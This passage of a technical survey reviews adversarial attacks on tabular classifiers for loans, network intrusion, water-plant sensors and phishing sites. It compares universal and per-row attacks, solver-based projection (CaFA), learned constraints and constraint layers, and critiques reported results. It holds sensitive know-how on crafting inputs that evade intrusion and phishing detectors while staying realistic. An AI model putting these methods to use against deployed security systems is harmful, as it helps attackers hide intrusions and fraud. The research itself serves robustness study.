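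Separate weights reduce the problem of units but don't remove it. In the loan example, an instalment that was too low by 16.6 units of currency became a violation of 0.008 after scaling. With ρ = 1, this violation adds only 0.008 to its multiplier per iteration, or 2.4 over 300 iterations if it persists.

The printed pseudocode for attacking a single row differs from these steps, probably because of a misprint. It sets ρ to the larger of the ceiling and the increased ρ, while the other version of the attack uses the smaller. As printed, it would raise every ρ to at least the ceiling at the first update, even for constraints that hold.

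### One change for many rows

One version of the attack finds a separate change for each row, and a universal version finds one change to add to every row of a class. A universal change saves time because an attacker can compute it in advance and apply it to rows that become available later.

If every row satisfies the linear equations Ax = b, a universal change δ preserves them in all rows as long as Aδ = 0. With an inequality, the row closest to violating it limits the change. For example, if one borrower has never closed a credit account, a universal change can't raise the number of open accounts by more than it raises the number of accounts ever held.

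Non-linear equations are much more restrictive than linear ones. At 1% interest a month, raising a loan by 500 adds 16.61 to the monthly instalment over 36 months, but only 11.12 over 60 months, so no single pair of changes to the loan and the instalment works for both terms. A universal attack on varied loans therefore has to leave most of the features in the formula unchanged.

The universal version keeps a separate multiplier for every combination of row and constraint, plus one per row for misclassification. With 400 rows and ten constraints, it has 4,400 multipliers. It requires success on every row, which is usually impossible. If the attack can't fool the model on one row, that row's misclassification multiplier grows at every iteration and increasingly dominates the gradient. The ceiling limits ρ but not the multipliers. To limit this effect, the attack returns the change from the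 iteration with the highest success rate on the training rows.

### Learning a constraint from data

For SWaT, Nishad and colleagues learn the constraint from the null space of the normal rows, which is the set of all vectors c such that xᵀc = 0 for every normal row x. They suggest summing the basis vectors of this space to get a single c.

The average of xᵀc separates normal from anomalous rows well on some datasets. On test data from medical devices, it was 0.0034 for normal rows and 0.1310 for anomalous ones. For a water distribution plant, the averages were 0.0097 and 0.2327. On ordinary network traffic they were much closer, at 0.0036 and 0.0055.

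However, adding the vectors can discard most of the information. Suppose a plant has two pairs of meters, and the meters in each pair always agree. The two equations are x₁ − x₂ = 0 and x₃ − x₄ = 0, and their sum is x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ = 0. If the first meter reads 0.3 too high and the third 0.3 too low, both equations fail but the sum still holds. The attack also checks only an upper limit on xᵀc, so an error that makes it strongly negative passes. Keeping all the basis vectors and limiting the product of x with each one from above and below would be stricter, and the attack could handle the extra constraints without changing its algorithm.

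### Results for the universal version

The experiments use five datasets: Lending Club loans (LCLD), a 2018 collection of network traffic (IDS), traffic from 40 medical devices (IoMT), data from the SWaT water treatment plant, and data from WADI, a water distribution plant with 123 sensors and actuators. The two water datasets have only the learned inequality as a constraint. IoMT combines it with known constraints, while LCLD and IDS use only known ones.

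ConAML and UAP are the baselines for the universal version. UAP is an older image attack that adds up small changes for one row after another and ignores domain constraints. The table shows the feasible success rate on unseen rows, with an L2 budget of 0.4, and the total run time.

| Dataset | New attack | ConAML | UAP | New attack, seconds | ConAML, seconds | UAP, seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
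| LCLD | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.5 | 843.3 | 882.7 |
| IDS | 58.3% | 10.3% | 4.4% | 7.3 | 414.5 | 388.2 |
| IoMT | 75.4% | 35.1% | 0.0% | 3.6 | 416.4 | 337.0 |
| SWaT | 49.6% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 2.6 | 458.1 | 283.6 |
| WADI | 12.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 3.3 | 415.1 | 395.0 |

Nishad and colleagues report gains of 2.90 to 47.90 percentage points over the strongest baseline, although the figures for IDS differ by 48.0 points. They also report that their attack is at least 45 times as fast, which matches the table. This speed comes mostly from processing all the rows in parallel. The new attack runs 600 iterations, while the baselines make up to 30 passes through the rows and take up to 20 steps on each row per pass, or up to 240,000 steps for 400 rows.

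The attack starts from normal rows that the network classified correctly, so a successful attack on traffic or sensor data raises a false alarm. False alarms could be harmful, for instance by causing operators to ignore alarms, but the attackers in the ConAML and FENCE experiments wanted to hide intrusions.

On LCLD, the universal attack has to make the network label good loans as bad, which is difficult partly because the network rarely labels any loan bad. It flags only about 2.5% of all loans and detects about 7% of the bad ones. Its accuracy is 80.7%, but labelling every loan good would give 80.3%. The network's bias towards "good" may partly explain the attack's 2.9% success rate, along with the difficulty of satisfying the instalment formula for every borrower at once.

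### Results for individual rows

The baselines for the individual version are MOEVA and plain PGD. In the shorter test, every method ran for 300 iterations, and MOEVA had a population of 64 candidates. In the longer test, methods could run for up to 625 iterations, and MOEVA had a population of 640. All entries are feasible success rates within a budget of 0.4.

| Dataset | New attack, 300 | MOEVA, 300 | PGD, 300 | New attack, 625 | MOEVA, 625 |
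|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LCLD | 45.2% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 56.6% | 69.4% |
| IDS | 83.8% | 63.4% | 2.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| IoMT | 97.8% | 95.2% | 12.6% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| SWaT | 91.2% | 89.0% | 32.8% | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| WADI | 25.6% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 28.8% | 28.0% |

The new attack is ahead on every dataset in the shorter test. With more computation, MOEVA overtakes it clearly on the loan data and slightly on IDS, and the two attacks are within a percentage point of each other on the other three datasets.

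The new attack runs much faster per iteration than MOEVA. In the longer test, an iteration took 5 to 8 milliseconds on every dataset except the loans, compared with 554 to 589 milliseconds for MOEVA. On the loans, it took 326 milliseconds and MOEVA took 2,030. All of these runs used ordinary processors because MOEVA's code can't run in parallel. In the shorter test, an iteration of the new attack took about two and a half times as long as one of PGD on the network and water data, a modest slowdown for enforcing constraints.

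Plain PGD's 32.8% success rate on SWaT is surprisingly high for an attack that ignores constraints. This suggests that the learned inequality rules out relatively few changes, so the success rates of over 90% don't show that the altered readings would obey the plant's physics.

### What the comparison leaves out

The experiments don't compare the new attack with C-PGD or CAPGD, although Nishad and colleagues cite the 2021 paper that introduced C-PGD. So the results don't show that adaptive weights outperform fixed ones. The new attack also differs from C-PGD in its objective, minimising distance instead of maximising the loss, and on LCLD and IDS it uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each feature. Any of these differences could improve the results.

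On the other three datasets, Nishad and colleagues found that keeping ρ at 1 worked well, so increasing it was evidently unnecessary. The penalty weights still changed because the multipliers adapted. To test directly whether this adaptation helps, one could freeze the multipliers at several values, leave everything else unchanged and compare the best result with that of the adaptive attack.

All the methods have the same L2 budget, but the paper doesn't specify a tolerance for constraint violations. This matters most for the loan data (LCLD). The attack accepts constraints of the form g(x) ≤ b, so an equation such as the instalment formula has to become two inequalities. A gradient method will almost never satisfy both exactly, but the task is much easier if an error of a few units of money is allowed. Without knowing the tolerance, we can't compare the 56.6% on LCLD with CAPGD's results,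 which also come from different networks and a budget of 0.5.

The budget isn't part of the minimisation either. The attack can shrink a change that exceeds 0.4 before evaluating it. Shrinking is safe for linear constraints but can break the instalment formula.

### Whole numbers and non-convex constraints

The attack needs a gradient for every constraint, so it can't use rules that exist only as a program returning "valid" or "invalid". It also has trouble with features that take only whole numbers or categories, which Nishad and colleagues don't discuss. In WADI, 43 of the 123 features are actuators such as pumps and valves. If the dataset records a pump only as on or off, a small continuous change gives it a state that doesn't exist. Rounding afterwards can undo the misclassification or break another constraint, and no multiplier prevents this unless the attack includes the rounding in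 its iterations.

Growing weights don't guarantee feasibility, even when the constraints are differentiable. In the earlier example, a port carries either no traffic or at least 40 bytes. If v is the number of bytes, this rule can be written as v ≥ 0 and v(40 − v) ≤ 0. Suppose the original value is 40, the budget allows 10 to 70, and a step moves v to 15. The violation shrinks as v falls towards 0, so the penalty pushes v down until it reaches the budget's limit of 10, where the row is still infeasible. A larger weight only pushes v harder away from the feasible values of 40 to 70, which lie on the other side of a peak in the penalty.

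In such a case, the multiplier grows without limit. Ramirez and colleagues treat this growth as a useful warning that a constraint may be impossible to satisfy, but in the port example a feasible value exists that the attack can't reach.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, address the related problem of when to trust an attack's output. They run image attacks with PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained problems, which reports the remaining constraint violation and estimates how close the result is to a stationary point, where small steps no longer improve it. In their tests, a run stopped when both measures fell below 0.01 or when it reached an iteration limit. A run that reaches the limit may need more time, but even a run that meets both tolerances has only found a nearly feasible point, and a better one may exist elsewhere.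 For tabular data, a violation of 0.01 could also be too large. If instalments are scaled by dividing them by 2,000, it corresponds to an error of 20 in the monthly payment.

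## Projecting finished examples with a logic solver

Most of the attacks described so far need a person to write down the constraints. Two studies learn them from data and enforce them only after the attack has finished. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, set out the procedure, and Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, adopted it. It has three stages:

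1. Learn constraints from genuine rows.
2. Run an attack that ignores the learned constraints.
3. Free some features of the altered row, hold the others at the values the attack chose, and let a solver look for values that satisfy every constraint.

A satisfiability solver searches for values that make a logical formula true, or reports that none exist. It works well with categories and if-then rules, which are hard to handle with gradients or Euclidean projection. The projection budget is the largest share of features that the solver may change, so a budget of 20% allows it to change at most two out of ten features.

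Both studies call the third stage projection, but the solver returns any row that satisfies the formula, not necessarily the nearest one. The formula also doesn't include the model's prediction, so the solver can undo the misclassification. The projection budget is the main protection against this, because more of the attack survives when the solver overwrites fewer features.

### Learning constraints by elimination

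Sheatsley and colleagues learn their constraints with an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. The algorithm starts with every constraint of a chosen form and deletes any that a genuine row of data violates.

Suppose each network flow has two features, a protocol (TCP or UDP) and a service (SSH, DNS or NTP). The data contain SSH and DNS over TCP, and DNS and NTP over UDP. A candidate constraint, or clause, lists some values for each feature and holds if at least one feature has a listed value. There are 12 such clauses, and the four genuine flows eliminate ten of them. Two survive:

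- The protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP.
- The protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.

Together they rule out SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, the two combinations missing from the data.

The 2021 experiments use a weaker version in which each clause can list only one value per feature. The example then has six clauses, and the genuine flows violate all of them, so the algorithm learns no constraints and SSH over UDP counts as feasible.

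Sheatsley and colleagues chose clauses with one value per feature because these give the attacker the most freedom, which they call the worst case. They prove that such clauses always accept the most combinations. In one of their examples, four of 16 possible combinations occur in the data. Clauses with one value per feature accept seven, clauses with two values accept five, and clauses with three values accept only the four in the data, which amounts to memorising them.

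For continuous features, a clustering algorithm first divides the values into ranges. The clauses refer to these ranges, so a change that stays within one range can't break any clause.

The number of candidate clauses is the product of the number of values each feature can take, so it grows exponentially with the number of features. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore reduced NSL-KDD, an intrusion-detection dataset, from 41 features to 11, which lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. They also used only ten of the 48 features in a dataset of phishing and legitimate websites. The botnet data from the earlier sections have 756 features, which would give at least 2^756 candidates.

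The algorithm kept 5,330 clauses for the intrusion data and 1,995 for the phishing data. Sheatsley and colleagues checked a few examples by hand and found that the clauses captured some real rules, for example that a connection refused during set-up carries no data.

### Choosing which features to free

The solver step first counts, for each feature of the altered row, how many clauses its current value satisfies. It then frees the 20% of features with the lowest counts, because changing a value that satisfies few clauses can break only those few. Sheatsley and colleagues call the freed features the "most constrained" and Ben-Tov and colleagues call them the "least constrained", but both use the same rule.

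The solver, a version of the DPLL algorithm, tries a value for one free feature, simplifies the remaining clauses and moves on to the next feature. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries another value. If an attack has produced SSH over UDP in the example above and the service is free, both DNS and NTP satisfy the clauses. One of them might fool the model while the other doesn't, but the solver doesn't take this into account when it picks a value.

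Sheatsley and colleagues tested this step on PGD and on their own attack, the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP). PGD changes every feature with a non-zero gradient, which can break more clauses than the solver can fix with two free features. CSP changes one feature per iteration. To push a row towards a target class, it looks for features whose increase raises the target's score and lowers the combined score of the other classes, or does the reverse. It multiplies the two rates of change, picks the feature with the largest product and moves it in the direction that favours the target. An untargeted variant moves the row away from its correct class.

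Both attacks also keep each feature within the range observed for the row's original class, which is meant to preserve what the traffic does. For example, an altered denial-of-service flow must keep a packet rate typical of such attacks.

### The 2021 results

After more than ten iterations, 60% to 82% of PGD's examples broke the learned constraints across the two datasets. At most 10% of CSP's examples broke them after ten iterations. The solver could fix nearly all of CSP's examples, but it failed on about 40% of PGD's phishing examples.

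In the phishing domain, projection restored 34% of model accuracy, which apparently means 34 percentage points. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that constrained domains are inherently more robust than unconstrained ones such as images.

However, examples that are still infeasible after projection count as correctly classified, as usual for robust accuracy, so the solver's failures raise the model's score. When Ben-Tov and colleagues summarise the 2021 results, they list 60% of PGD's phishing examples as feasible after projection and the same 60% as both feasible and misclassified. If those figures are right, every example that the solver fixed still fooled the model, and the remaining accuracy came entirely from examples that it couldn't fix by changing two features. (The 2021 paper does report that, after fewer iterations, the model correctly classified many of the projected examples.)

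The same first author had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) found that constraints "do not appear to make a domain robust". Its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on NSL-KDD and a newer intrusion dataset, about as often as on images.

That attack enforced the constraints by repairing examples as it went. If it switched a flow's service from one that uses UDP to one that uses TCP, it also changed the protocol and set every feature that doesn't apply to TCP to zero. It changed only about four features per row on average. The constraints were simpler, since they only tied features to protocols, and the attacker had all 41 original features to work with instead of 11. The attack still succeeded about half the time when the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features.

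In preliminary tests for the 2021 paper, Sheatsley and colleagues also enforced the learned clauses at every iteration. They found that the feasible rows around some inputs formed small, separate groups, which confined the attack. Projecting only at the end avoids this because the attack can cross infeasible regions.

### CaFA's attack stage

CaFA has the same three stages but uses a different method in each. Its attack, TabPGD, adapts PGD to tabular data and enforces types and bounds throughout, leaving only the relations between features for the solver to enforce afterward.

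TabPGD measures each change relative to the feature's range. Ben-Tov and colleagues set ε to 1/30, so a feature that runs from 0 to 240 can change by up to 8, and one that runs from 0 to 1 by up to 0.033. TabPGD also scales the step size to the range, whereas plain PGD uses a uniform step that can be negligible for one feature and very large for another.

The attack rounds whole-number features after each step. According to the text, it rounds to the nearest whole number, but this would usually undo the step. At the reported step size of ε/100, the feature with a range of 240 moves by 0.08 per iteration, and rounding returns it to its previous value, so the code presumably rounds in the direction of the step.

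For categorical features, TabPGD sums each one-hot column's gradient over all iterations so far and selects the category with the largest total. The 1/30 limit doesn't apply to these features, so the attack can switch from any category to any other.

TabPGD stops as soon as the model misclassifies the row. This keeps the change small, but it can leave the row close to the model's decision boundary, where a small correction by the solver may reverse the prediction.

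An extension reduces the number of changed features. After each successful run of TabPGD, it estimates how much each feature contributed by multiplying its change, relative to its range, by its gradient. It freezes the feature with the lowest score at its original value and runs TabPGD again. It repeats this until the attack fails or has run 30 times. On phishing data with ten features, the extension reduced the average number of changed features in successful examples from 5.5 to 2.1. The solver then raised the average to 3.1.

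Ben-Tov and colleagues designed CaFA for neural networks and left other models to future work. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) has since applied CaFA to kernel machines, which classify a row by its similarity to training rows.

### Denial constraints

CaFA learns denial constraints, a type of rule from database research. Each one lists comparisons between two rows that must not all be true at once. For loans, a denial constraint could forbid the first loan from having a lower instalment than the second when its amount and rate are at least as high and its term is the same or shorter.

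CaFA tests a single altered row by pairing it with a genuine reference row. Suppose the reference is a loan of 9,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, with an instalment of 298.93. The constraint then forbids any instalment below 298.93 for a loan of at least 9,000, at a rate of at least 1% a month, over 36 months or less. A loan of 10,000 on the same terms fails the test if its instalment is 290 but passes if it is 315, although the correct figure is 332.14. More reference rows would rule out more wrong instalments, but no practical number would make the test equivalent to the instalment formula.

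Ben-Tov and colleagues allow comparisons only within the same feature, because the mining software becomes too slow otherwise. A rule such as "the address has more characters than digits" therefore has to be approximated by many rules, each with its own pair of thresholds.

The mining software, FastADC, also keeps constraints that up to 1% of pairs of training rows violate, so one corrupt record can't eliminate a useful rule, as it could in Valiant's algorithm. But some genuine rows will break the constraints.

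Checking every denial constraint against every training row would be too slow, so CaFA ranks the constraints. Constraints rank higher if they are short, well supported by the data and rarely violated. The main experiments use the top 5,000 constraints, with one reference row for each.

### Soundness and completeness

A set of constraints is complete if it accepts every genuine row, and sound if it rejects every impossible one. Ben-Tov and colleagues estimate completeness as the share of genuine test rows that satisfy all the constraints. To estimate soundness, they break a known rule in each of a group of genuine rows that satisfy the constraints, then count how many of the altered rows the set rejects.

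They measured both on a dataset about a bank's marketing calls, for which earlier work had identified four rules. One rule is that if the bank never contacted a client in a previous campaign, that campaign's outcome must be "unknown".

| Constraint set | Number of constraints | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Valiant's | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, smallest set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
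| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Valiant's set is large, but it misses more than 90% of the broken rows. A row breaks a one-value clause only if every feature differs from the value the clause lists for it. Changing one feature of a genuine row can therefore break a clause only if that feature was the only match.

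The 2021 paper proves that the version of Valiant's algorithm with all possible clauses gives a sound set, but the experiments use the one-value version, which has no such guarantee.

The 75.1% figure for the chosen set also has limits. At least one of the four rules is not a true law of the domain, because it requires clients with administrative jobs to have a secondary education, and an administrator could have a degree. The test also breaks each rule with a random value, which is often far from the original, so the set may detect fewer of the smaller changes that attacks make.

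In exchange for higher soundness, the chosen denial constraints reject 11.7% of genuine test rows in the bank data, 15.3% in a census dataset called Adult, and 4.6% in the phishing data. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned Valiant's clauses from training rows alone and applied them to test rows, the clauses rejected only 1.7% of genuine rows in the intrusion data and 0.45% in the phishing data.

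With learned constraints, an attack may start from a row that already violates them, so the solver has to correct the original data as well as the attack's changes.

### Freeing as few features as possible

CaFA's solver, Z3, handles numerical comparisons directly, so continuous features don't need to be divided into ranges. CaFA ranks the features as Sheatsley and colleagues did, but it searches for the smallest number that works, up to half of the features, instead of always allowing 20%.

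CaFA uses binary search to find the smallest number of features it needs to free. With ten features, it might first free three. If the solver finds a solution, CaFA tries fewer, and if not, it tries more. This works because each larger selection contains the smaller ones, so a solution with three free features is also available with four. The formula also includes the types, the bounds and the limit of 1/30 on changes, so the solution can't exceed the perturbation budget.

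Projection fails if the solver finds no feasible row or if the row it finds no longer fools the model. The appendix to the CaFA paper gives enough detail to tell the outcomes apart. These figures are for a standard neural network, with denial constraints and the extension that reduces the number of changed features.

| Outcome | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feasible and misclassified | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |
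| Feasible, classified correctly | 34.8% | 39.1% | 29.3% |
| Infeasible | 6.7% | 33.6% | 38.3% |

On the phishing data, the solver nearly always found a feasible row, and the main problem was keeping it misclassified. The attack fooled the model on 94.0% of rows before projection and on 63.5% afterwards, including infeasible rows. On the other two datasets, the solver often failed to find a feasible row, and projection often undid the misclassification.

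A simple improvement to CaFA would be to generate several solutions with the solver, run each through the model, and keep any that are still misclassified. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest building misclassification into the projection but don't test this.

### A robust domain or a weak attack

Ben-Tov and colleagues dispute the conclusion that constraints make a domain robust. They ran CaFA on the same phishing dataset, using Valiant's constraints instead of denial constraints. No code for the 2021 attacks was public, so they compared CaFA with the published results, their own reconstruction of the 2021 PGD attack, and a tuned version of PGD.

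| Attack | Feasible before projection | Feasible after projection | Feasible success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CaFA | 77.7% | 100% | 87.6% |
| PGD, tuned | 3.3% | 100% | 67.1% |
| CSP, as reported in 2021 | 80.0% | 100% | 60.0% |
| PGD, as reported in 2021 | 25.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| PGD, reconstructed | 2.8% | 89.4% | 32.4% |

The reconstructed PGD, the tuned PGD and CaFA were all tested on the same data with the same type of constraints, but their success rates range from 32.4% to 87.6%, so the domain can't explain the difference. CaFA also succeeded much more often than PGD on the bank data (87.8% vs. 26.9%) and on Adult (83.2% vs. 51.2%).

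How much the constraints reduce the success rate also depends on the attack. CaFA fooled the phishing model on 94.0% of rows when it ignored relations between features, and on 87.6% when it had to satisfy Valiant's clauses. The drop is about 6 points (the figures come from separate experiments), compared with the 34 points that Sheatsley and colleagues attributed to the constraints.

Several differences between the studies complicate the comparison with the published results. Sheatsley and colleagues attacked a network with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons, while Ben-Tov and colleagues used five layers of 128. CaFA's solver could free half of the features instead of a fifth. The two studies also grouped continuous values differently, and CaFA does not keep a row within the range of its original class. The reconstructed PGD scored barely half of the original's reported score, which shows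 how much such details matter. We therefore can't tell how much of the 27.6-point gap between CaFA and the best 2021 result comes from the better attack.

Even so, the 2021 conclusion seems to come more from a weak attack with a small projection budget than from the phishing domain itself. The tuned PGD alone beat both 2021 results.

Domain constraints may still offer some protection, because Valiant's clauses are so loose that satisfying them is weak evidence that a row could exist. With the stricter denial constraints, CaFA's success on the phishing data falls from 94.0% to 58.5%. Some of the rows where the attack no longer succeeds may have no feasible adversarial example within the budget, but the solver may also have returned one feasible row when another would have worked.

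The choice of constraints can matter as much as the choice of attack. With the same model and attack on the bank data, CaFA succeeded on about 78% of rows with a small set of denial constraints and on about 30% with a set close to the chosen one.

### Comparison with C-PGD and MOEVA

The main experiments compare CaFA with C-PGD and MOEVA, all given the same denial constraints. The table shows feasible success rates on the standard neural network, averaged over three runs of 1,000 test rows.

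| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TabPGD, then solver | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| TabPGD with fewer changed features, then solver | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |
| MOEVA | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| C-PGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| PGD, then solver | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |

Both versions of CaFA beat the other attacks on every dataset. PGD followed by the solver did poorly, though better than the 0% that Simonetto and colleagues had found with a different solver. The choice of attack before the solver therefore matters a lot.

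Reducing the number of changed features helped only without projection. On the phishing data, it raised the feasible success rate from 19.3% to 47.4% without the solver, because changing fewer features breaks fewer relations. With the solver, it lowered the rate from 67.0% to 58.5% and made little difference on the other datasets. The rate may have dropped because an attack that depends on two features can fail when the solver overwrites a third.

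C-PGD had the opposite problem from the solver. It fooled the network on at least 99% of rows in every dataset, but its outputs satisfied the constraints only 3.7% of the time on phishing, 10.9% on bank and 25.5% on Adult. Ben-Tov and colleagues gave the penalties a weight of 0.1, so the classification loss probably outweighed them. They say they chose the settings to maximise feasible success, but don't report results for other weights.

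They also ran PGD and C-PGD with an ε of 100, which is practically no limit, while CaFA could change each numerical feature by only a thirtieth of its range. A large budget makes it easier to fool the model but moves the row far from real data, where it is more likely to break constraints. A smaller budget and a larger weight would probably have narrowed the gap.

Denial constraints are also a poor match for C-PGD. Each one forbids several comparisons from all holding at once, so the first must fail, or the second, and so on. C-PGD's penalty for "or" is usually not convex, and it had 5,000 such rules to satisfy. Its repair function can't fix violations because the rules contain no equations. Solvers handle "or" directly. The results therefore favour solvers for this kind of constraint, but don't carry over to a domain governed by a few equations.

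MOEVA came closer on the phishing data, where it changed fewer features than CaFA (2.0 compared with 3.1) but moved them much further. Its largest change to a numerical feature averaged 20% of the range, compared with 2% for CaFA. On TabNet, CaFA led MOEVA by 44.1% to 37.3% on phishing, 17.6% to 12.6% on bank and 43.7% to 30.7% on Adult. Without access to the constraints, MOEVA was ahead on phishing and Adult, so CaFA's advantage there depends on the solver. CaFA was also much faster than MOEVA, taking about as long as plain PGD.

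Ben-Tov and colleagues define the success rate over all test rows and don't mention removing those that the model misclassifies before any attack. On the bank data, the network gets 11% of unaltered rows wrong, so MOEVA's 8.8% success rate might be no better than leaving the data alone.

### From feasible rows to real web pages

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether feasible rows were realisable. They took 11 real phishing pages that their model had detected, attacked the feature vectors, and then tried by hand to build a working page to match each altered vector. In the best case, they could build pages that evaded the model for six of the 11 sites (about 55%).

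Enforcing types and bounds made some of the vectors realisable, and changing fewer features made more of them realisable. Projecting onto the denial constraints didn't improve the result further. With only 11 sites, each one accounts for 9 percentage points, so a small benefit couldn't have shown up in the results.

The researchers examined the failures and found that the learned constraints included coarse relations, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but left out finer ones between different proportions of links. For example, the share of links that lead nowhere and the share that lead to other sites can't add up to more than 100%. A feature vector that breaks this rule can't belong to a real page, even if it satisfies all 5,000 learned constraints. Comparisons within a single feature can't express a sum, so CaFA could only have approximated the rule. A person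 can write it as a single linear inequality, which ordinary projection can enforce exactly.

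## Constraint layers and learned refinement

CaFA's solver runs after the attack has finished, so the attack can't account for which values the solver will overwrite. A constraint layer instead makes the correction inside the neural network that produces the altered row. As the network's final step, it adjusts the output until the constraints hold, and gradients can pass through it during training.

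*How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) presents a constraint layer for generators, networks that learn to produce artificial rows resembling real ones. The same layer later became part of an attack.

### From inequalities to bounds

The layer accepts linear inequalities and processes the features in an order that the user chooses. For each feature x_i, it rewrites the inequalities as limits that depend only on features earlier in the order. With lb_i for the largest lower limit and ub_i for the smallest upper limit, the output is

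$$x_i' = \min\big(\max(x_i,\ lb_i),\ ub_i\big).$$

Take a patient's highest and lowest haemoglobin readings, M and m. M can't be below m, and suppose that m can't be below 5. If the order is M and then m, the limits on m are 5 and M. A suitable m exists only if M is at least 5, so the layer adds M ≥ 5 to its list before it processes any rows. It then clamps M to at least 5, and m to between 5 and the new M:

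| Generated (M, m) | M after clamping | m after clamping |
|---|---:|---:|
| (12, 3) | 12 | 5 |
| (9, 12) | 9 | 9 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 5 |

The last row shows why the layer needs the extra inequality. Without it, M would stay at 3, and m would have to be at least 5 and at most 3.

The order of the features affects the result. If m comes first, (9, 12) becomes (12, 12) instead of (9, 9). Both changes have length 3, while projection would give (10.5, 10.5), a change of length 2.12. Stoian and colleagues call an output optimal if no other feasible row is at least as close to the generated row in every feature. All three corrections meet this definition, so the layer doesn't necessarily find the nearest feasible row.

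An attacker could protect immutable features by putting them first in the order. Their values come from a real row, so feasible values exist for the remaining features and the layer does not need to change the immutable ones.

Preparing the list can take a lot of computation. Removing a feature with 10 lower and 10 upper limits replaces 20 inequalities with up to 100, and repeated removals can make the list grow exponentially. This didn't happen in the experiments by Stoian and colleagues, which had at most 31 constraints per dataset. In all but one of 30 comparisons, the layer added at most about 0.03 seconds to the time to generate 1,000 rows.

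### Gradients through the layer

ConAML and CAPGD can move in the wrong direction because their gradient steps ignore how changing one feature alters the features computed from it. A constraint layer avoids this because the gradient through it includes those effects. Suppose the loss rises by 1 per unit of M and falls by 4 per unit of m, and the layer has just lowered m from 12 to 9 to match M. Raising M by 1 now raises both outputs by 1, so the loss changes by 1 − 4 = −3. The attack therefore lowers M to increase the loss.

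While the layer is clamping m, the generated value of m has no effect on the output. The output is 9 whether the network produces 12 or 11, so the gradient for m is zero and this part of the loss does not move m toward a feasible value.

### Either-or constraints

In *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) extended the layer to linear inequalities joined by "or", which can also express if-then rules. In their house-price data, for example, a house in one of two particular zip codes must cost more than $400,000.

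Such rules can leave a feature with several separate allowed intervals. If a value falls between two intervals, the layer moves it to the nearer boundary. In the earlier example of a port that carries either no traffic or at least 40 bytes, a value of 15 becomes 0 and 25 becomes 40. The formula rounds ties up, so 20 also becomes 40.

The layer can also handle the version of this example with a budget of 10 to 70 bytes, where both alternating projections and growing penalty weights failed. An L∞ budget is another pair of linear limits, so an attacker could include it among the layer's constraints. The boundary at 0 then violates the budget, so a value of 15 becomes 40. An L2 budget involves squares, so the layer can't include it exactly.

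When a rule involves several features, the result still depends on the order in which the layer corrects them. The layer changes the first feature as little as possible, then the second as little as possible given the first, and so on. This avoids searching every region for the nearest valid row overall.

On the house data, every row from all five generators that Stoian and Giunchiglia tested broke at least one rule. With the older layer, which enforces only the plain linear rules, violation rates ranged from 2.6% to 100%. The new layer reduced them to zero. Generating 1,000 rows took 0.13 seconds with the new layer and 0.05 seconds without it. The usual alternative, discarding infeasible rows and generating more, hadn't produced 1,000 rows after 24 hours.

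Neither layer can enforce the loan instalment formula, because the formula multiplies features together. A violation rate of zero on the loan data (LCLD) therefore covers only the linear and either-or rules on the list.

### Where the 99% figure comes from

The figure of up to 99% infeasible rows in the 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues comes from the 2024 paper that introduced the constraint layer. In that paper, 99.9% of the rows produced by the generators CTGAN and TVAE on the intensive-care data (WiDS) violated at least one constraint. For a third generator, WGAN, the rate was 100% on LCLD, so the maximum is slightly higher than the review's figure.

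These figures are for ordinary generators, not adversarial attacks, and they vary widely. TVAE broke a constraint in only 3.0% of rows on the phishing data (URL), and in 14 of the 30 combinations of generator and dataset, fewer than half of the rows were infeasible. In the 2025 paper, WGAN's rate on LCLD was 47.5% instead of 100%, so the training run and the list of constraints evidently make a large difference.

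Equations raise the violation rate because a generator of continuous values almost never satisfies one exactly. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language-model agents to find equations and other constraints in training data. In one set of its results, average violation rates on five datasets were 98.2% to 100% before correction and zero afterwards.

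### Generators as attacks

The review found 14 attacks that train a model to produce adversarial rows, and 12 of them use generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish generated rows from real ones. Most of these attacks target cybersecurity models, and few are compared with one another.

Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning*, adapted four generators: WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN and TVAE. The first three are GANs, and TVAE learns to compress and reconstruct rows. An ordinary generator starts from random noise, but these start from the row under attack and return an altered version. Training minimises

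$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{generator}} - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \beta\,\|\delta\|.$$

The first term rewards rows that resemble real data, the second rewards a high loss in the model under attack, and the third keeps the change δ small. The researchers searched for the best α and β between 1 and 100.

They tested each generator without a constraint layer, with one added only when producing the final rows, and with one present throughout training. They extended the linear layer to handle some if-then rules and ordered the features at random.

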